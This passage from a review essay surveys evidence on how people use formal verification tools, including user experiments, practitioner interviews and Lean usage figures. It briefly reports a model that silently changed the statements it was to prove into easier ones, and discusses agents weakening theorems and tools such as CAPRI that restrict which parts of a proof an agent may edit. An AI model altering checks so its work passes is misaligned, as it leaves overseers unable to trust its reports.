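The experiment did not test whether students learned anything. Carreira and colleagues also summarise a less encouraging experiment by Capozucca and colleagues, in which students wrote specifications in the B-method, another formal language. Access to ChatGPT did not make the specifications more correct, and students who relied on it less did better.

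In 2026 Faria and colleagues tested their annotation generator, the code-editor tool mentioned among the benchmarks, on seven master's students with six weeks' experience of Dafny. The students received working code for six small tasks, such as reversing a list or finding its smallest number, and had to supply the specifications and proof hints. Four students used the tool for one half of the tasks and worked by hand on the other half, and the other three did the reverse. They had up to 15 minutes per task and an hour overall.

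Students succeeded on 85.7 per cent of tasks with the tool and 42.1 per cent without it, and the average time fell from 11.1 to 6.2 minutes. The first percentage is 18 of 21. The second matches 8 of 19 but no whole number out of 21, so the count may leave out two unaided attempts. If both had succeeded, the unaided rate would have been 48 per cent, still well below the rate with the tool.

These 42 tasks come from seven people, so they are not independent observations, and the researchers were testing their own tool. The difference is probably real, but its size is very uncertain. The code also came with tests, written by somebody who knew both Dafny and the intended answer, that would pass only if the specification was right. A student who accepted a weak specification from the tool would therefore see an error.

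### Programmers fixing a bug

Huang, Mustafin and colleagues (2025), in *Do AI models help produce verified bug fixes?*, got nearly the opposite result. They gave programmers up to two hours to correct nine faulty programs in Eiffel, a language whose programs include specifications called contracts. Participants could submit each attempt to AutoProof, which checks code against its contracts. In the easiest task, a function should return the absolute value of a number but returns negative numbers unchanged. AutoProof rejects the function until the programmer changes "x" to "−x" for negative inputs.

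The researchers randomly assigned 14 volunteers to work with GPT-4o mini and 15 to work without AI. Four people in the AI group did not turn up, leaving 10 with AI and 15 without. The group without AI solved more tasks and had higher minimum, median and maximum scores. Nobody in the AI group solved the hardest task. But AI seemed to help people who were new to programming, and perhaps also people who knew Eiffel very well.

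Recordings of the sessions suggest this happened because GPT-4o mini repeatedly proposed plausible fixes that AutoProof rejected, and programmers kept asking for more, sometimes until they gave up. Less experienced programmers sent 25 prompts on average, compared with 4.9 for experienced ones. The most successful approach was to give the model both the code and AutoProof's output, then apply the model's suggestions selectively.

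Huang and colleagues sensibly avoid detailed statistics with so few people. The groups may also have differed in skill by chance, and GPT-4o mini was a small model even in 2025, so the result is weak evidence about the models of late 2026. It qualifies Kleppmann's argument that a model's wrong proofs do little harm because the checker rejects them. AutoProof rejected the wrong fixes, but a person had to spend time dealing with each rejection. When an agent runs the loop by itself, as in the newer benchmarks, the machine does most of that work.

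The participants in this experiment were closer to ordinary users than those in the two student experiments. Too few of the programmers had experience with this kind of verification for the researchers to analyse the experienced ones separately. Even so, people without AI help solved many of the tasks. However, the researchers had supplied the contracts, and the fault was in the code in all but one task. In that task, the contract for a clock allowed the hour to be set to 24. AutoProof could detect this only because another part of the contract required the hour to be below 24, and the program would have passed if both parts had allowed 24.

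### Reading a specification

Siu, Leahy and Mann (2023), in *STL*, asked 62 adults whether a specification expresses what it should, a question no verifier can help with. Forty-nine of them were not familiar with formal methods. Most participants were volunteers from the general public, and the researchers also invited specialists.

The setting was a game of capture the flag on a grid. The blue team had to reach a flag and carry it home without running into the red team, whose players never moved. Participants saw a starting position and a specification in signal temporal logic, a language for conditions that must hold at particular times. They had to decide whether every plan that met the specification would win, some plans that met it would lose, or no plan could meet it.

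Suppose the specification is "blue reaches the flag within 20 steps and never touches red". It doesn't require blue to carry the flag home, so it allows a plan in which blue reaches the flag and stays there, as well as the winning plans a reader can easily picture. A sorting specification that requires only an ordered output has the same kind of omission.

Participants judged 30 specifications each and got 13.6 right on average, or 45 per cent. Half the specifications in the pool were valid, so someone who answered "valid" every time would have scored about 50 per cent.

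People answered "valid" more often than not, both when the specification was valid and when it allowed blue to lose. The researchers suspect that people stop checking once they find one plan that wins. This bias is especially harmful in a reviewer, whose job is to find bad specifications.

Each specification appeared as a formula, indented English or a decision tree. Participants preferred the English, but the format made no significant difference to how often they were right. This is a problem for products that show reviewers an English version of each rule, because even an accurate translation, such as Amazon's templates produce, doesn't help a reader notice what the rule leaves out.

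People familiar with formal methods scored somewhat higher, but they were as confident when they were wrong as when they were right. Participants earned $0.67 for each correct answer, and the best could earn $50 in total.

The task was harder than many real ones. It was new to all the participants, each answer had three options, and they could not run the game. A company's rule about parental leave is simpler than a plan that unfolds over time, and the person reviewing it knows the subject. So the 45 per cent figure doesn't apply to other kinds of specification, although the tendency to approve may well apply.

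People with more training also misread specifications. The experiments in *Little Tricky Logic* (2022) used linear temporal logic, a simpler relative of the language in the flag game, with students and with researchers in formal methods and robotics. Both groups made similar mistakes, some of them with the word "until". In this logic, "the light is red until someone presses the button" requires someone to press it eventually. It also allows the light to stay red afterwards, which few people would expect from the English sentence.

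Siu and colleagues report that those participants made many mistakes when turning English into logic but did fairly well in the other direction. This gives some support to de Moura's view that formal statements are easier to read than to write, though only for people who have had lessons. Siu and colleagues reanalysed the data and found that trained readers also had the most trouble with cases that did not match the specification.

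They also describe an older experiment by Bollin and colleagues with students on a specification course. The students read the symbols of the language Z correctly 89 per cent of the time, but logical implications only 79 per cent and incomplete operations only 63 per cent.

### Reading an explanation

People who don't program could skip the specification and ask the AI system to explain what its code does. Virk and Liu (2025), in *Non-programmers Assessing AI-Generated Code*, tested this with marketing and sales professionals who had never worked as programmers or data scientists. Ten people took part in the first survey and 18 in the second.

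The participants read eight analyses of 27 weeks of sales data from an imaginary television company. An AI model (Llama 3.1) had written and run the code, and participants saw only an explanation of its methods and results. The researchers had checked each explanation against the code and corrected any errors, so the explanations were accurate even though the analyses were flawed. Each task came with a warning that the AI often makes mistakes. Participants received $8, with a $6 bonus for the three who were best at finding flaws.

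Participants caught no flaw consistently, and all of them missed some of the serious ones. One question was how much sales would rise if the company chose the best price between $800 and $1,200. The AI had tried only $1,000. Five of the ten people in the first survey noticed this, although spotting it requires no knowledge of statistics. Most people also missed that an analysis of sudden sales peaks ignored holidays, which marketing people know about. They were better at spotting an explicit mistake than a missing step. The omissions in the flag game caused similar trouble.

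In the second survey, the researchers laid out each explanation as numbered steps, and eight out of nine people noticed the single price. When the researchers also listed two alternatives for every step, only four out of nine noticed it, though the alternatives seemed to help on some other tasks. With nine people per version, these differences are only weak evidence.

Virk and Liu did not give the same tasks to data scientists, so we don't know how many of the flaws an expert would have caught. Some of the flaws are also matters of judgement, such as leaving out a useful variable. But the participants had advantages that ordinary chatbot users lack: a warning beside each answer, a bonus for doubting it and a researcher who made sure that the explanation was accurate. When an ordinary user reads an explanation and clicks "approve", that is weak evidence that the analysis is right.

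Formal verification alone would not have fixed this. A verifier could prove that the code finds the best price among the prices it tried, and the explanation would correctly describe this result, but someone would still have to notice that the specification should have covered the whole range.

### Confirming a readable query

Councilman, Fu and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Formal Verification of LLM-Generated Code from Natural Language Prompts*, propose that users should confirm a specification that looks almost like English. They built a system called Astrogator for Ansible, a language for setting up and managing many computers from a central one. In their design, it works in these steps:

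1. The user describes the task in ordinary words.
2. An AI model turns the description into a formal query, and the user confirms or rejects it.
3. An AI model writes the Ansible program.
4. Astrogator works out what the program would change on the computers and checks that this includes everything in the query.
5. The user reviews a list of anything else the program does or takes for granted.

For example, a user might ask to move the file at /scratch/file.txt to /home/user/data.txt. The query is then `move file from remote "/scratch/file.txt" to remote "/home/user/data.txt"`. The request left out which computer each file is on, but the word "remote" in the query specifies it. When the researchers asked six models to copy a file in a similar task, all six treated the original as being on the central computer.

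The query language also hides details that an untrained person couldn't check. The user confirms "install numpy" (a Python package), and Astrogator looks up the package's name, which is "python3-numpy" on some versions of Linux. This is a good division of labour, because experts can check such facts once for everybody.

The six models wrote 1,260 programs for 21 tasks. Tests on real systems, and inspection by hand for one task, showed which programs were correct.

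| | Astrogator accepted | Astrogator rejected |
|---|---|---|
| 334 correct programs | 277 (83%) | 57 (17%) |
| 926 incorrect programs | 70 (8%) | 856 (92%) |

Only 27 per cent of all the programs were correct, compared with about 80 per cent of the 347 that Astrogator accepted. The other 70 accepted programs were wrong. Most of the models that wrote the programs were small and are now old. If a newer model got 90 per cent of programs right and Astrogator's error rates stayed the same, about 1 per cent of accepted programs would be wrong.

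Councilman and colleagues did not test any of this on users. They wrote the queries by hand, so the experiment does not cover the translation in step 2 or the user's confirmation of it. It also leaves out step 5. This omission matters a great deal, because 49 of the 70 wrong programs were for a single task, copying a file from one place to another on the remote computer. These programs copied it from the central computer instead, and Astrogator accepted them on the assumption that the file there has the right contents. Astrogator lists such assumptions in its output, and the researchers think a user could easily reject an unreasonable one. They may be right, but having the relevant facts in front of them was not enough for the marketing professionals.

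Astrogator accepted seven other wrong programs because its query language differs from English. In English, a query like "if file foo not exists then create file foo" implies that an existing foo should be left alone. The query language doesn't carry that implication, so Astrogator accepted programs that overwrite an existing file. A user could read the query carefully, agree with it and still lose the file. The researchers suggest changing the language to match the everyday meaning. That would solve this case, but they would have to watch people use the language to find others.

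### From finishing a proof to getting the right guarantee

The students in Porto who did well with AI help had already spent weeks learning Dafny. They also had a specification, tests that would expose a wrong one, or a researcher to mark it. An untrained person who asks a chatbot for verified code has none of these. In the ChatGPT experiment, AI helped most with writing code for a given specification, and newer models increasingly write both that code and its proof on their own. The user still has to judge whether the specification is right, and untrained people were poor at that in the flag game. Better models won't necessarily change this, since those participants used no AI.

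To help people judge specifications, Siu and colleagues suggest having them choose the right one from several, which would remove the temptation to approve the only one on offer. They also suggest showing examples of what a specification allows. Several of the business users likewise asked for graphs and concrete results instead of descriptions of methods. In the flag game, a useful example would be a plan in which blue reaches the flag and stays there. A solver can often find such examples automatically, and people can see that something is wrong with them without knowing formal logic.

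To test these ideas directly, researchers could give people without training a task whose correct outcome the researchers know, and have an AI system write the specification, code and proof. Half of the specifications would contain a realistic mistake. Some participants would read the specification in English, others would see examples of what it allows, and all would decide whether to accept the program. The researchers would then measure how many faulty specifications each group approves and how many good ones it rejects.

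## Interviews and surveys: what keeps programmers from using verification

In the experiments, researchers installed the tools and chose tasks that people could finish in a few hours. A programmer who wants to use verification at work has to choose the task, get the tools running, persuade colleagues, and keep the proof valid when the code or the prover changes. Most of the evidence on these obstacles comes from interviews and surveys, mostly of people who already knew how to verify software.

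### The people interviewed

For *Toward Practical Deductive Verification* (2025), Brugger, Denis and Müller interviewed 30 users of proof assistants and automated verifiers. Only three described themselves as software developers or proof engineers. The rest were researchers and students, and 17 of the 30 had helped develop a tool they used. But 27 of the interviews covered work for or with a company. The table shows how many of the 29 people in the final analysis raised each obstacle.

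| Obstacle | People who raised it (of 29) |
|---|---|
| Verification takes a lot of expertise | 19 |
| Automated verifiers are slow | 16 |
| It is hard to explain results to non-experts | 15 |
| The tools are immature | 13 |
| The tools are hard to learn | 12 |
| Working out the proof is hard | 12 |
| Proofs need upkeep as the code changes | 12 |
| The cost outweighs the benefit | 10 |

The interviews were open conversations, so more people might have agreed with a point if asked about it directly. Eight people were looking forward to AI help with specifications and proofs, which suggests that few of them had much of it yet.

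Between September 2024 and March 2025, Mugnier, Zhou and colleagues interviewed 14 people who had worked on Dafny projects of more than 500 lines (*On the Impact of Formal Verification on Software Development*, 2025). They divided the participants into two groups. "Formal-first" developers knew formal methods well and later applied them to real software. "Engineering-first" developers were experienced software engineers who took up verification for a project, so they are the closest this study comes to ordinary users.

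Formal-first developers tended to find Dafny simple and learn it as they went, while engineering-first developers complained of a steep learning curve. When a proof failed, the formal-first group often wanted to find the root cause, whereas the engineering-first group might prefer a suggested fix that let them get on with their work.

In code reviews, formal-first developers concentrated on the specification, while engineering-first developers concentrated on the code that would run. The second group had a good reason, because Dafny translates verified programs into languages such as Java or Go, and nobody has proved that translation correct. One participant's verified routine failed its tests because the translation was wrong.

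*Formal Methods in Dependable Systems Engineering* (Gleirscher and Marmsoler, 2020) reports an online survey from before AI assistance, with 216 responses collected between August 2017 and March 2019. Respondents generally saw formal methods as useful but hard to use. They rated scaling to large systems as the toughest problem, followed by skills and education. Those who planned to use formal methods less in future ranked poor tools first.

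### Installing the tool

One of Brugger and colleagues' interviewees said there had been too little investment in tools "that anybody can download and run". Nine of the 29 people interviewed had to change their code because the verifier didn't support some feature of the programming language, such as floating-point numbers. Another interviewee warned that people who try a new way of working and run into a barrier go back to the old one.

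AI agents can run installation commands and read error messages, so they probably make installation easier, but none of these studies measured this. *Developing Formally Proven Code with AI* (Ochem, 2026) is a very enthusiastic account of an agent working with a prover, but Ochem installed the tools himself before the agent started. A beginner may also overlook a faulty set-up, as González did in his project on the Riemann Hypothesis.

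### Writing the specification

Eleven of the 29 said that verification works only when the requirements are clear. One of them said the bottleneck was getting the intention out of someone's head and into words or formulas. Another found specifications harder to understand than code.

The Dafny users had several ways of dealing with this. Some wrote the specification first to test whether the design made sense. Others first wrote a working program that they could show to colleagues. Two participants wrote the requirements in English and used a tool called Duvet to copy each one into the program beside the formula that expresses it. An untrained colleague can then at least read what the formula is supposed to mean, but the team also has to keep the English requirements up to date.

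A participant's example shows how a reviewer can spot a weak specification. A function called *applyDiscount* takes an amount and a percentage and returns that percentage of the amount, so €80 and 25 per cent give €20. The specification requires an amount of at least 0 and a percentage between 0 and 100, but guarantees only that the result is not negative, so a function that always returned 0 would pass.

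The proof never needs the upper limit of 100, because even 300 per cent of €80 isn't negative. An unused condition like this suggests that the guarantee is too weak. Adding "the result is no greater than the amount" would make the proof need the limit, though the function that returns 0 would still satisfy the guarantee. The participant said that engineers without a background in formal methods often wrote unused conditions. Most programmers could learn to look for them without knowing how the solver works.

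AI agents have moved the effort from writing specifications to reviewing them. In *LLM-Assisted Verification in Dafny* (2026), for example, Claude Code drafts the specifications, code and proofs, and people review them. Donaldson urges special care before letting AI write both specifications and proofs, and recommends testing specifications, including by fuzzing.

*Machine-Generated, Machine-Checked Proofs for a Verified Compiler (Experience Report)* (2026) describes a model that silently changed the statements it was supposed to prove into easier ones. Statement comparison is designed to catch such changes.

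### Reading a failed proof

Dafny initially rejected *applyDiscount*, although the function met its weak specification. Dafny reported that it could not prove the result was at least 0, and gave the location but no reason. An inexperienced user guessed that the solver had trouble with the percentage and added a hint that the percentage divided by 100 lies between 0 and 1, but that didn't help. The solver had not inferred that multiplying two non-negative numbers gives a non-negative number, and adding that fact as a hint made the proof succeed.

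All 14 participants debugged proofs by adding intermediate statements to find out what Dafny could already prove. One recalled needing about 50 at a single point. The hardest part is often deciding whether the program is wrong, the specification is wrong, or the solver has failed to prove something true. A counterexample can settle the question by giving an input for which the program fails. Ten of Brugger and colleagues' interviewees considered counterexamples useful. Only one of the Dafny users reported using Dafny's counterexamples, and he found it hard to tell genuine ones from false alarms.

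AI agents have made the most progress on this step. *Harnessing Code Agents for Automatic Software Verification* reports that an agent running on Claude Opus 4.7 proved all 4,257 lemmas in four core modules of Iris, a logic for reasoning about programs whose parts run at the same time and share memory. The agent also proved 217 lemmas about parts of Rust's standard library, and had no human help with either set. Experts had already stated every lemma, and the original proofs are public, so the model may have seen some of those proofs in training. Even so, a person would need years of training to find these proofs by hand.

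Agents can also get stuck in ways the Dafny users would recognise. The model in the compiler report could edit files and run Rocq, but it could not see the list of known facts that Rocq shows to human users, and it often got their names wrong. During long sessions it lost track of the proof and reread files, and it sometimes worked on easy cases instead of hard ones. The last two gaps in one proof depended on a false assumption the model had made. It fixed the proof once it identified the problem. If it hadn't, an untrained user could not have told whether the gaps were difficult or impossible to fill.

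### Waiting for the checker

One interviewee gets annoyed if a proof takes more than ten seconds, and another called it unbearable to wait more than 30 seconds for useful feedback. Delays often come from giving the solver too much information. Some Dafny users found that large proofs sent it gigabytes of text. They split long proofs into short lemmas and hid definitions that a proof didn't need. Several also limited the solver's work, so that a proof that needed too much would fail early. But two of them kept having to raise the limit as the project grew.

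Splitting also works for model checking. For *Reality Check on Formal Methods in Industry* (2025), Chiari, Camilli and colleagues interviewed seven engineers who use Dezyne, a commercial tool for software that controls machines. Their companies include Philips and the chip-equipment maker ASML. If a component is too complex to verify, the engineers divide it into smaller ones, and one said this had always cut checking time to minutes. Four of the seven thought Dezyne scaled well, but they still wanted researchers to work on scaling, probably because dividing a component takes time.

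With AI agents, the wait is less of a nuisance because the programmer can do something else in the meantime, but it hasn't gone away. Ochem writes that running the prover took up most of his agent's session. *LLM-Assisted Verification in Dafny* tries to shorten the wait by measuring how much computation each step requires and having Claude Code restructure the steps that require the most. The Dafny users did the same work by hand.

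### Fitting proofs into the build

Many teams run tests automatically after every change to their code, a practice called continuous integration. Eleven of Brugger and colleagues' interviewees checked their proofs this way and found it very useful for noticing when a change had broken something.

Other parts of the process fit less well. Eight interviewees had trouble combining verified and unverified code, since a proof may assume properties of its inputs that the unverified code doesn't guarantee. Engineering teams rejected automatically generated code because they found it unreadable. With Dafny, a single change can alter the specification, the proof and the translated program, so reviewers have about three times as much to review. Two participants wrote their own scripts to separate the three for reviewers.

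One participant gained colleagues' trust by running the verified program alongside the old one for months and comparing their answers. The comparison revealed seven or eight differences that extensive fuzzing had missed. He called this method the "gold standard". It also suits ordinary users, who can compare two answers without reading a proof.

Dezyne avoids some of these problems. Engineers describe each component in a language that resembles ordinary programming, and the tool checks the description and generates C or C++ code from it. Many of the checks are the same for every program, such as checking that no two components can wait for each other forever. Engineers can also add their own. For a simplified cruise control, Dezyne takes only seconds to check that the throttle never stays engaged while the driver is pressing a pedal.

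The engineers told Chiari and colleagues that Dezyne changed how they designed software but caused only minor changes in later stages, where they spent less time looking for defects. They found complex algorithms hard to express. One said his main problem was knowing whether he was modelling the right thing. Five of the seven also thought it possible to assess the quality of complex systems without formal methods. The reports are encouraging, but the company that makes Dezyne selected the participants and employs one of the paper's authors.

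AI agents could presumably write the scripts that connect a verifier to a build, though none of these studies tested this. If agents also edit proofs, the build must check that they haven't weakened a theorem to make it succeed instead of repairing the proof. For Isabelle, *CAPRI* (2026) proposes a file that specifies which part of the proof the agent may edit, and a separate program that rejects changes anywhere else.

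### Keeping proofs valid

Proofs can stop working even when the program hasn't changed. Dafny users reported that proofs broke after an update to Dafny or its solver, or when they ran the same files on a different computer. One spent a month restructuring proofs. Another described having to redo finished work as "soul crushing". Many of the people Brugger and colleagues interviewed therefore preferred to verify code that rarely changes, but they also advised starting verification early in a project, when code changes most.

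In the older survey, by contrast, respondents rated maintenance the least difficult of the listed problems. This is probably because Gleirscher and Marmsoler asked about many kinds of formal methods, including some, such as model checking, that usually involve no handwritten proof to repair. Of the practitioners, those who used theorem proving were among the most likely to call maintenance a tough problem.

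Proofs can also help with maintenance. Several Dafny users said that proofs let them make bold optimisations, because the verifier would detect any change that broke the specification.

Ochem describes repairing a proof he had written about seven years earlier, which showed that some code for moving data in memory was correct. The code was in SPARK, a version of the programming language Ada in which programs contain their own specifications. The code had not changed, but newer versions of the prover search for proofs differently, and the latest one could no longer complete this proof.

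Ochem knew how to fix it. He would run the prover, list the checks that failed, retry them with longer time limits and add hints where necessary. He expected this to take several days and put it off for years. In 2026 he gave an AI agent the code, his original blog post about it and some general advice. The agent changed the proof's hints and reran the prover repeatedly for about an hour until the proof passed. He then asked the agent to make the proof less demanding. The time limit for each check fell from 600 seconds to 120, which may also make the proof less likely to break again.

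Ochem is chief product officer of AdaCore, the company that sells the SPARK tools, so he has an interest in showing that upkeep now takes little effort. But he published both sets of changes, and anyone who knows SPARK can inspect them. The "several days" is his estimate for work that nobody did. The case was also favourable, because the program was already correct, the file explained why, and the man who had written the proof was there to judge the result.

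His example doesn't show what happens when the program itself changes. *How Stable Are LLM-Generated Proofs Under Program Refactoring?* (2026) tests this by altering programs and rerunning their proofs. Among proofs of 10 to 30 lines, AI-written ones still worked after 43.0 per cent of the alterations, compared with 10.8 per cent for the reference proofs. Some failures were trivial, and adding a single name to the proof fixed 109 of 139 that seemed suitable for this repair, but this is little evidence about harder failures. *Automated Testing and Repair for Verified Compilers Generated by a Coding Agent* (2026) describes a system that repairs bugs in a compiler and then updates the correctness proof to match.

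A series of small repairs can change what a project is meant to prove, even when each one seems acceptable. *Contract-Aware Rescue of a Drifted Isabelle Development* (2026) calls this "theory drift". The study follows one project that used ChatGPT to look for proofs, and records 23 stable versions and 36 different broken ones. This is a single case, but drift would be especially hard for an untrained user to notice, because every accepted version passes the checker.

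Agents have most clearly reduced upkeep where the requirement stays the same. If a shop decides to cap its discounts at 50 per cent, somebody still has to change the specification.

### Programmers who never considered verification

The samples in all these studies heavily favor people who persisted with verification over people who gave up or never started. Mugnier and colleagues required participants to have experience of a large Dafny project. Brugger and colleagues excluded their thirtieth interview because the interviewee turned out to have no experience with this kind of verification. Gleirscher and Marmsoler advertised mainly in specialist groups, and only 36 of their 216 respondents had never applied formal methods in any field.

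The ranking of obstacles could therefore be very different among programmers in general. Only people who already have proofs to check complain about slow checkers. Programmers who gave up during installation would name a different problem, and those who have never heard of formal verification couldn't say what keeps them from using it.

Some surveys reach more ordinary developers, but they ask about checking code in general rather than formal verification. Sonar (2026) surveyed more than 1,100 professional developers. Although 96 per cent did not fully trust AI-generated code, only 48 per cent said they always verified it before committing it (adding it to the project). "Verify" can include reading or testing the code. Thirty-eight per cent said reviewing AI code took more effort than reviewing a colleague's. Sonar sells tools for checking code and benefits from the impression that developers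 need more help with checking, so the exact figures deserve some caution.

*Perspective on AI and quantum open-source software* (2026), a survey not tied to any such product, gives more detail about methods but covers an unusual group. It reports how 621 people in quantum computing check AI-written code. Manual review was the most common method, at 79 per cent, followed by automated tests at 60 per cent. Seventeen per cent said they used formal verification, and 5 per cent said they did no checking. The figure for formal verification is surprisingly high, but the answers are self-reported and come from a mathematical field, and some respondents may not have meant machine-checked proofs.

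Developers want more automatic checking. *To Copilot and Beyond* (2026) analyses written answers from 860 Microsoft developers about the AI tools they would like. Most of their wishes concerned checking quality, preferably while they were writing or changing code. Formal verification could provide some of those checks, and developers would not have to learn it if it ran in the background inside their editor.

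## Usage figures: how many people use formal verification, and who they are

Few formal verification tools have published user counts, so most available figures count things that are easier to record, such as editor extensions, forum accounts and university courses. Of these tools, Lean has the fullest public record.

### Lean's install count

Many people write Lean in the text editor VS Code, using a free extension that shows errors and the two blue ticks. The Lean FRO's *About* page lists over 30,000 installs of this extension in 2024 and over 100,000 in total by September 2025. De Moura's slides of May 2026 give a figure of over 250,000.

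The May figure combines 143,000 installs from VS Code's own marketplace with 107,000 from Open VSX, which supplies the same extensions to other editors. The September figure seems to cover only the marketplace, where installs rose by about 43 per cent, so the two totals don't show that the number of users grew two and a half times in eight months. De Moura's January figure of 90,000 installs, in *The State of Lean* (2026), looks like a decline, but it counts only installs since the start of 2024.

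Lean's install count has grown faster on Open VSX than on the marketplace. It was 40,000 in August 2025, according to the forum discussion *Are there many Lean users now?* (2025), and rose to about 2.7 times that in nine months. *Open VSX Registry surpasses 300 million monthly downloads* (Loungou, 2026) lists the AI-based editors Cursor and Windsurf among the products that rely on this registry. Some of the new installs are therefore probably from people who program with AI help, although the counts don't show which editor anyone used.

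| What is counted | Earlier figure | Latest figure |
|---|---|---|
| Installs from VS Code's marketplace | Almost 90,000 (August 2025) | 143,000 (May 2026) |
| Installs from Open VSX | 40,000 (August 2025) | 107,000 (May 2026) |
| Members of Lean's forum | 10,000 (September 2024) | 12,000 (August 2025) |
| Stars on GitHub, which work like bookmarks | 5,000 (February 2025) | 7,500 (March 2026) |
| GitHub projects that depend on Lean | – | 9,000 (May 2026) |
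| University courses taught so far | 1 (January 2015) | 50 (May 2025) |

The courses are a total over ten years. If each had 30 students, they would have reached 1,500 people, far fewer than the installs.

### Why an install is not a user

The forum discussion began when someone saw that Axiom had received over 1,000 applications for a job posting and wondered whether Lean now had tens of thousands of users. Another member pointed out that Axiom was also hiring machine-learning engineers. Shreyas Srinivas explained that the install count is too high because it counts people with several computers more than once and includes people who installed Lean for a workshop and never used it again. It also includes the two or three dozen virtual machines (simulated computers) on which he had installed it himself. He thought the number would be impressive even if only 20 per cent of the installs came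 from active users. The 20 per cent was a supposition, but nobody in the discussion had a better figure.

The count also misses people, such as beginners who try Lean in a web browser without installing anything. AI agents don't need an editor because they can run the checker from the command line. The Lean FRO's roadmap for September 2026 to February 2027 describes AI-generated proofs as a major and growing source of use for two of Lean's proof-finding tools. An AI company could check a million proofs on its servers without adding an install to the count. Someone who asks a chatbot for a proof and lets it run Lean on a remote machine isn't counted either.

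A better measure would be the number of people who use Lean each month. The Lean FRO chose monthly active users as a key measure in its first roadmap and reported a 49 per cent increase in its review of that year, but the percentage alone doesn't show how many users there were. In 2025 a forum member proposed an anonymous total count, but others were wary of any tracking, and one asked whether anybody needed to know the number. Someone suggested a survey instead, but the people most likely to answer it would be those already active on the forum.

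Install counts also don't measure how carefully people check their proofs. The Lean FRO says in the roadmap that external checking must stop being an "expert-only activity", and it plans a single command that re-checks a whole project with one or more kernels.

### Lean users as a share of developers and chatbot users

Estimates of the number of software developers depend on who counts as one, and chatbot companies count users differently. The table therefore assumes 25 million developers and 500 million chatbot users. Both round numbers are deliberately low, so the true shares are probably smaller than those in the table.

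| Assumed number of Lean users | Share of 25 million developers | Share of 500 million chatbot users |
|---|---|---|
| 250,000, if every install is a different person | 1% | 0.05% |
| 50,000, if a fifth of the installs are active users | 0.2% | 0.01% |
| 12,000, the forum's membership | About 0.05% | About 0.002% |

Even in the first row, there is only one Lean user for every 2,000 chatbot users. The middle column also overstates Lean use among developers, because it counts every Lean user as a software developer and many are mathematicians.

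Comparing Lean's installs with those of other extensions avoids the guess about developers. In June 2026 Ionide, the VS Code extension for the general-purpose programming language F#, had 1,942,186 installs, almost 14 times as many as Lean had on the same marketplace a month earlier. F# is far from one of the most popular languages. De Moura reports that RedMonk, which ranks languages by activity on two programming websites, placed Lean near Nim and Smalltalk in 2025, with Coq at the bottom. That is remarkable for a proof assistant, but few working programmers have ever written Nim or Smalltalk.

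### Rocq, TLA+, Dafny and Verus

For other tools, the evidence is mostly about who the users are. *Lessons for Interactive Theorem Proving Researchers from a Survey of Coq Users* reports on 466 responses collected in February 2022, in what was then the largest survey of proof-assistant users. According to a summary of the results, the community leaned towards computer science, and half of the respondents lived in France or the United States, though newcomers lived in a wider range of countries. Respondents chose whether to answer, so the survey gives a minimum number of Rocq users but no upper limit.

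TLA+ is a language for describing how a system should behave, often before anyone writes the code. *2025 tlaplus community event*, a blogger's notes on the first such event in North America, counts about 20 participants, half from universities and half from industry. The blogger already knew most of them. This suggests a small core of enthusiasts, but it is weak evidence about TLA+ use in general because many users of a tool don't travel to meetings about it.

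Dafny and Verus don't seem to have a public record like Lean's. The interviews with 14 Dafny users were meant to show how people work with Dafny, not how many use it.

Editor extensions for industrial tools can have very few installs. Prover Studio, an extension from the company Prover for writing formal descriptions of systems and their safety properties, had 1,151 in June 2026. A low count doesn't necessarily mean the tool is unimportant, because a few engineers can verify a system that carries thousands of passengers a day.

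### People who learn to use the tools

Much of the organised teaching is for people who already have advanced training in mathematics or computer science. The Simons Foundation's *From Trust to Verification* describes a two-week Lean workshop in June 2025 for 57 postdocs, graduate students and other early-career researchers. They started with undergraduate exercises and helped finish a formal proof of the prime number theorem, which describes how primes become rarer among larger numbers. The article also mentions a 23-year-old who solved an open problem in early 2026 with ChatGPT and Lean. Such cases show that a young person with a chatbot can sometimes get a useful formal proof, but nobody has counted how many people try and fail.

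Some ordinary engineers have learned formal verification at work. *Lessons from Formally Verified Deployed Software Systems* (Huang, Ebersold and colleagues, 2026) reviews 32 deployed systems that were formally verified. For one of them, SHOLIS, the team took a five-day course in a specification language and a ten-day course in SPARK, then spent 19 person-years on verification. Engineers on iFACTS, a British air traffic control system, came from different programming backgrounds and also learned the tools. But seven of the 32 project teams reported that an average developer would find their technology difficult, and most projects had researchers helping with the verification.

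In these examples, lack of training seems a smaller obstacle than it did in the interviews. Three weeks of courses is practical for a company that builds aircraft systems, but a lot to ask of someone who wants a reliable script for a mailing list. The engineers on these projects also had experts to help them when a proof failed.

DARPA, the US military's research agency, runs a programme called PROVERS to make formal methods usable by engineers who are not experts in them. It doesn't seem to have published how many such engineers have used these methods, or how many systems they have verified without an expert's help, so for now the programme is evidence of demand for easier tools but not of their use.

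### Verified systems in service

Far more people use formal verification indirectly, but their number is even harder to establish. Between December 2020 and October 2021, Huang and colleagues used the research literature and a questionnaire to look for verified systems. They found 65 candidates, 32 of which met their criteria. They could confirm that 21 of these were still active, meaning that people were using them or developing new features.

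Nineteen of the 32 are compilers, libraries or operating systems that other software depends on. Most of the rest control aircraft, trains and similar equipment. The researchers found no application in service with a formally verified graphical interface, so none of the proofs covered the part of a program that an ordinary user sees and clicks on.

The number of new projects had been roughly constant since 2005. The search ended in 2021, before AI systems could write proofs, so the survey can't show whether they have changed the trend. It also missed any company that keeps its verification private, and covered no healthcare or AI software. Huang and colleagues conclude that formal verification is "still not mainstream", mainly because every project needs at least one expert.

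People who use a widely installed verified system are not necessarily protected by a proof. Teams behind 22 of the 32 systems relied on some unverified code. The proof may also cover only an old version, with code that the developers replaced years ago. Microsoft's Hyper-V, which lets one computer run several operating systems, is among the survey's success stories, but Microsoft later retired the tools it had developed to verify Hyper-V. Huang and colleagues had trouble finding out whether teams verified their updates, and they report that many projects stopped verification after completing the first proof.

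### Cedar, SymCrypt and other services

Two Amazon services, Verified Permissions and Verified Access, use Cedar, whose nightly tests link the proved Lean model to the Rust program that customers run. *How We Built Cedar* (2024) describes this method as a compromise, since in principle Amazon could have compiled the Lean model and deployed that. According to de Moura's May slides, a test takes 5 microseconds in Lean and 7 in Rust. At 100 million tests a night, that comes to

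100,000,000 × (5 + 7) microseconds = 1,200 seconds

or about 20 minutes of processor time, a very low price for checking the link every day.

Suppose a photo-sharing company uses Cedar. Amazon might have proved that Cedar refuses every request that no rule allows, but that proof can't rule out specification errors in the company's own rules. If a programmer means to let a user's friends see her albums but types "everyone" instead of "friends", Cedar will correctly show the albums to everyone. The user knows nothing about Cedar and can only notice that a stranger has seen her photos.

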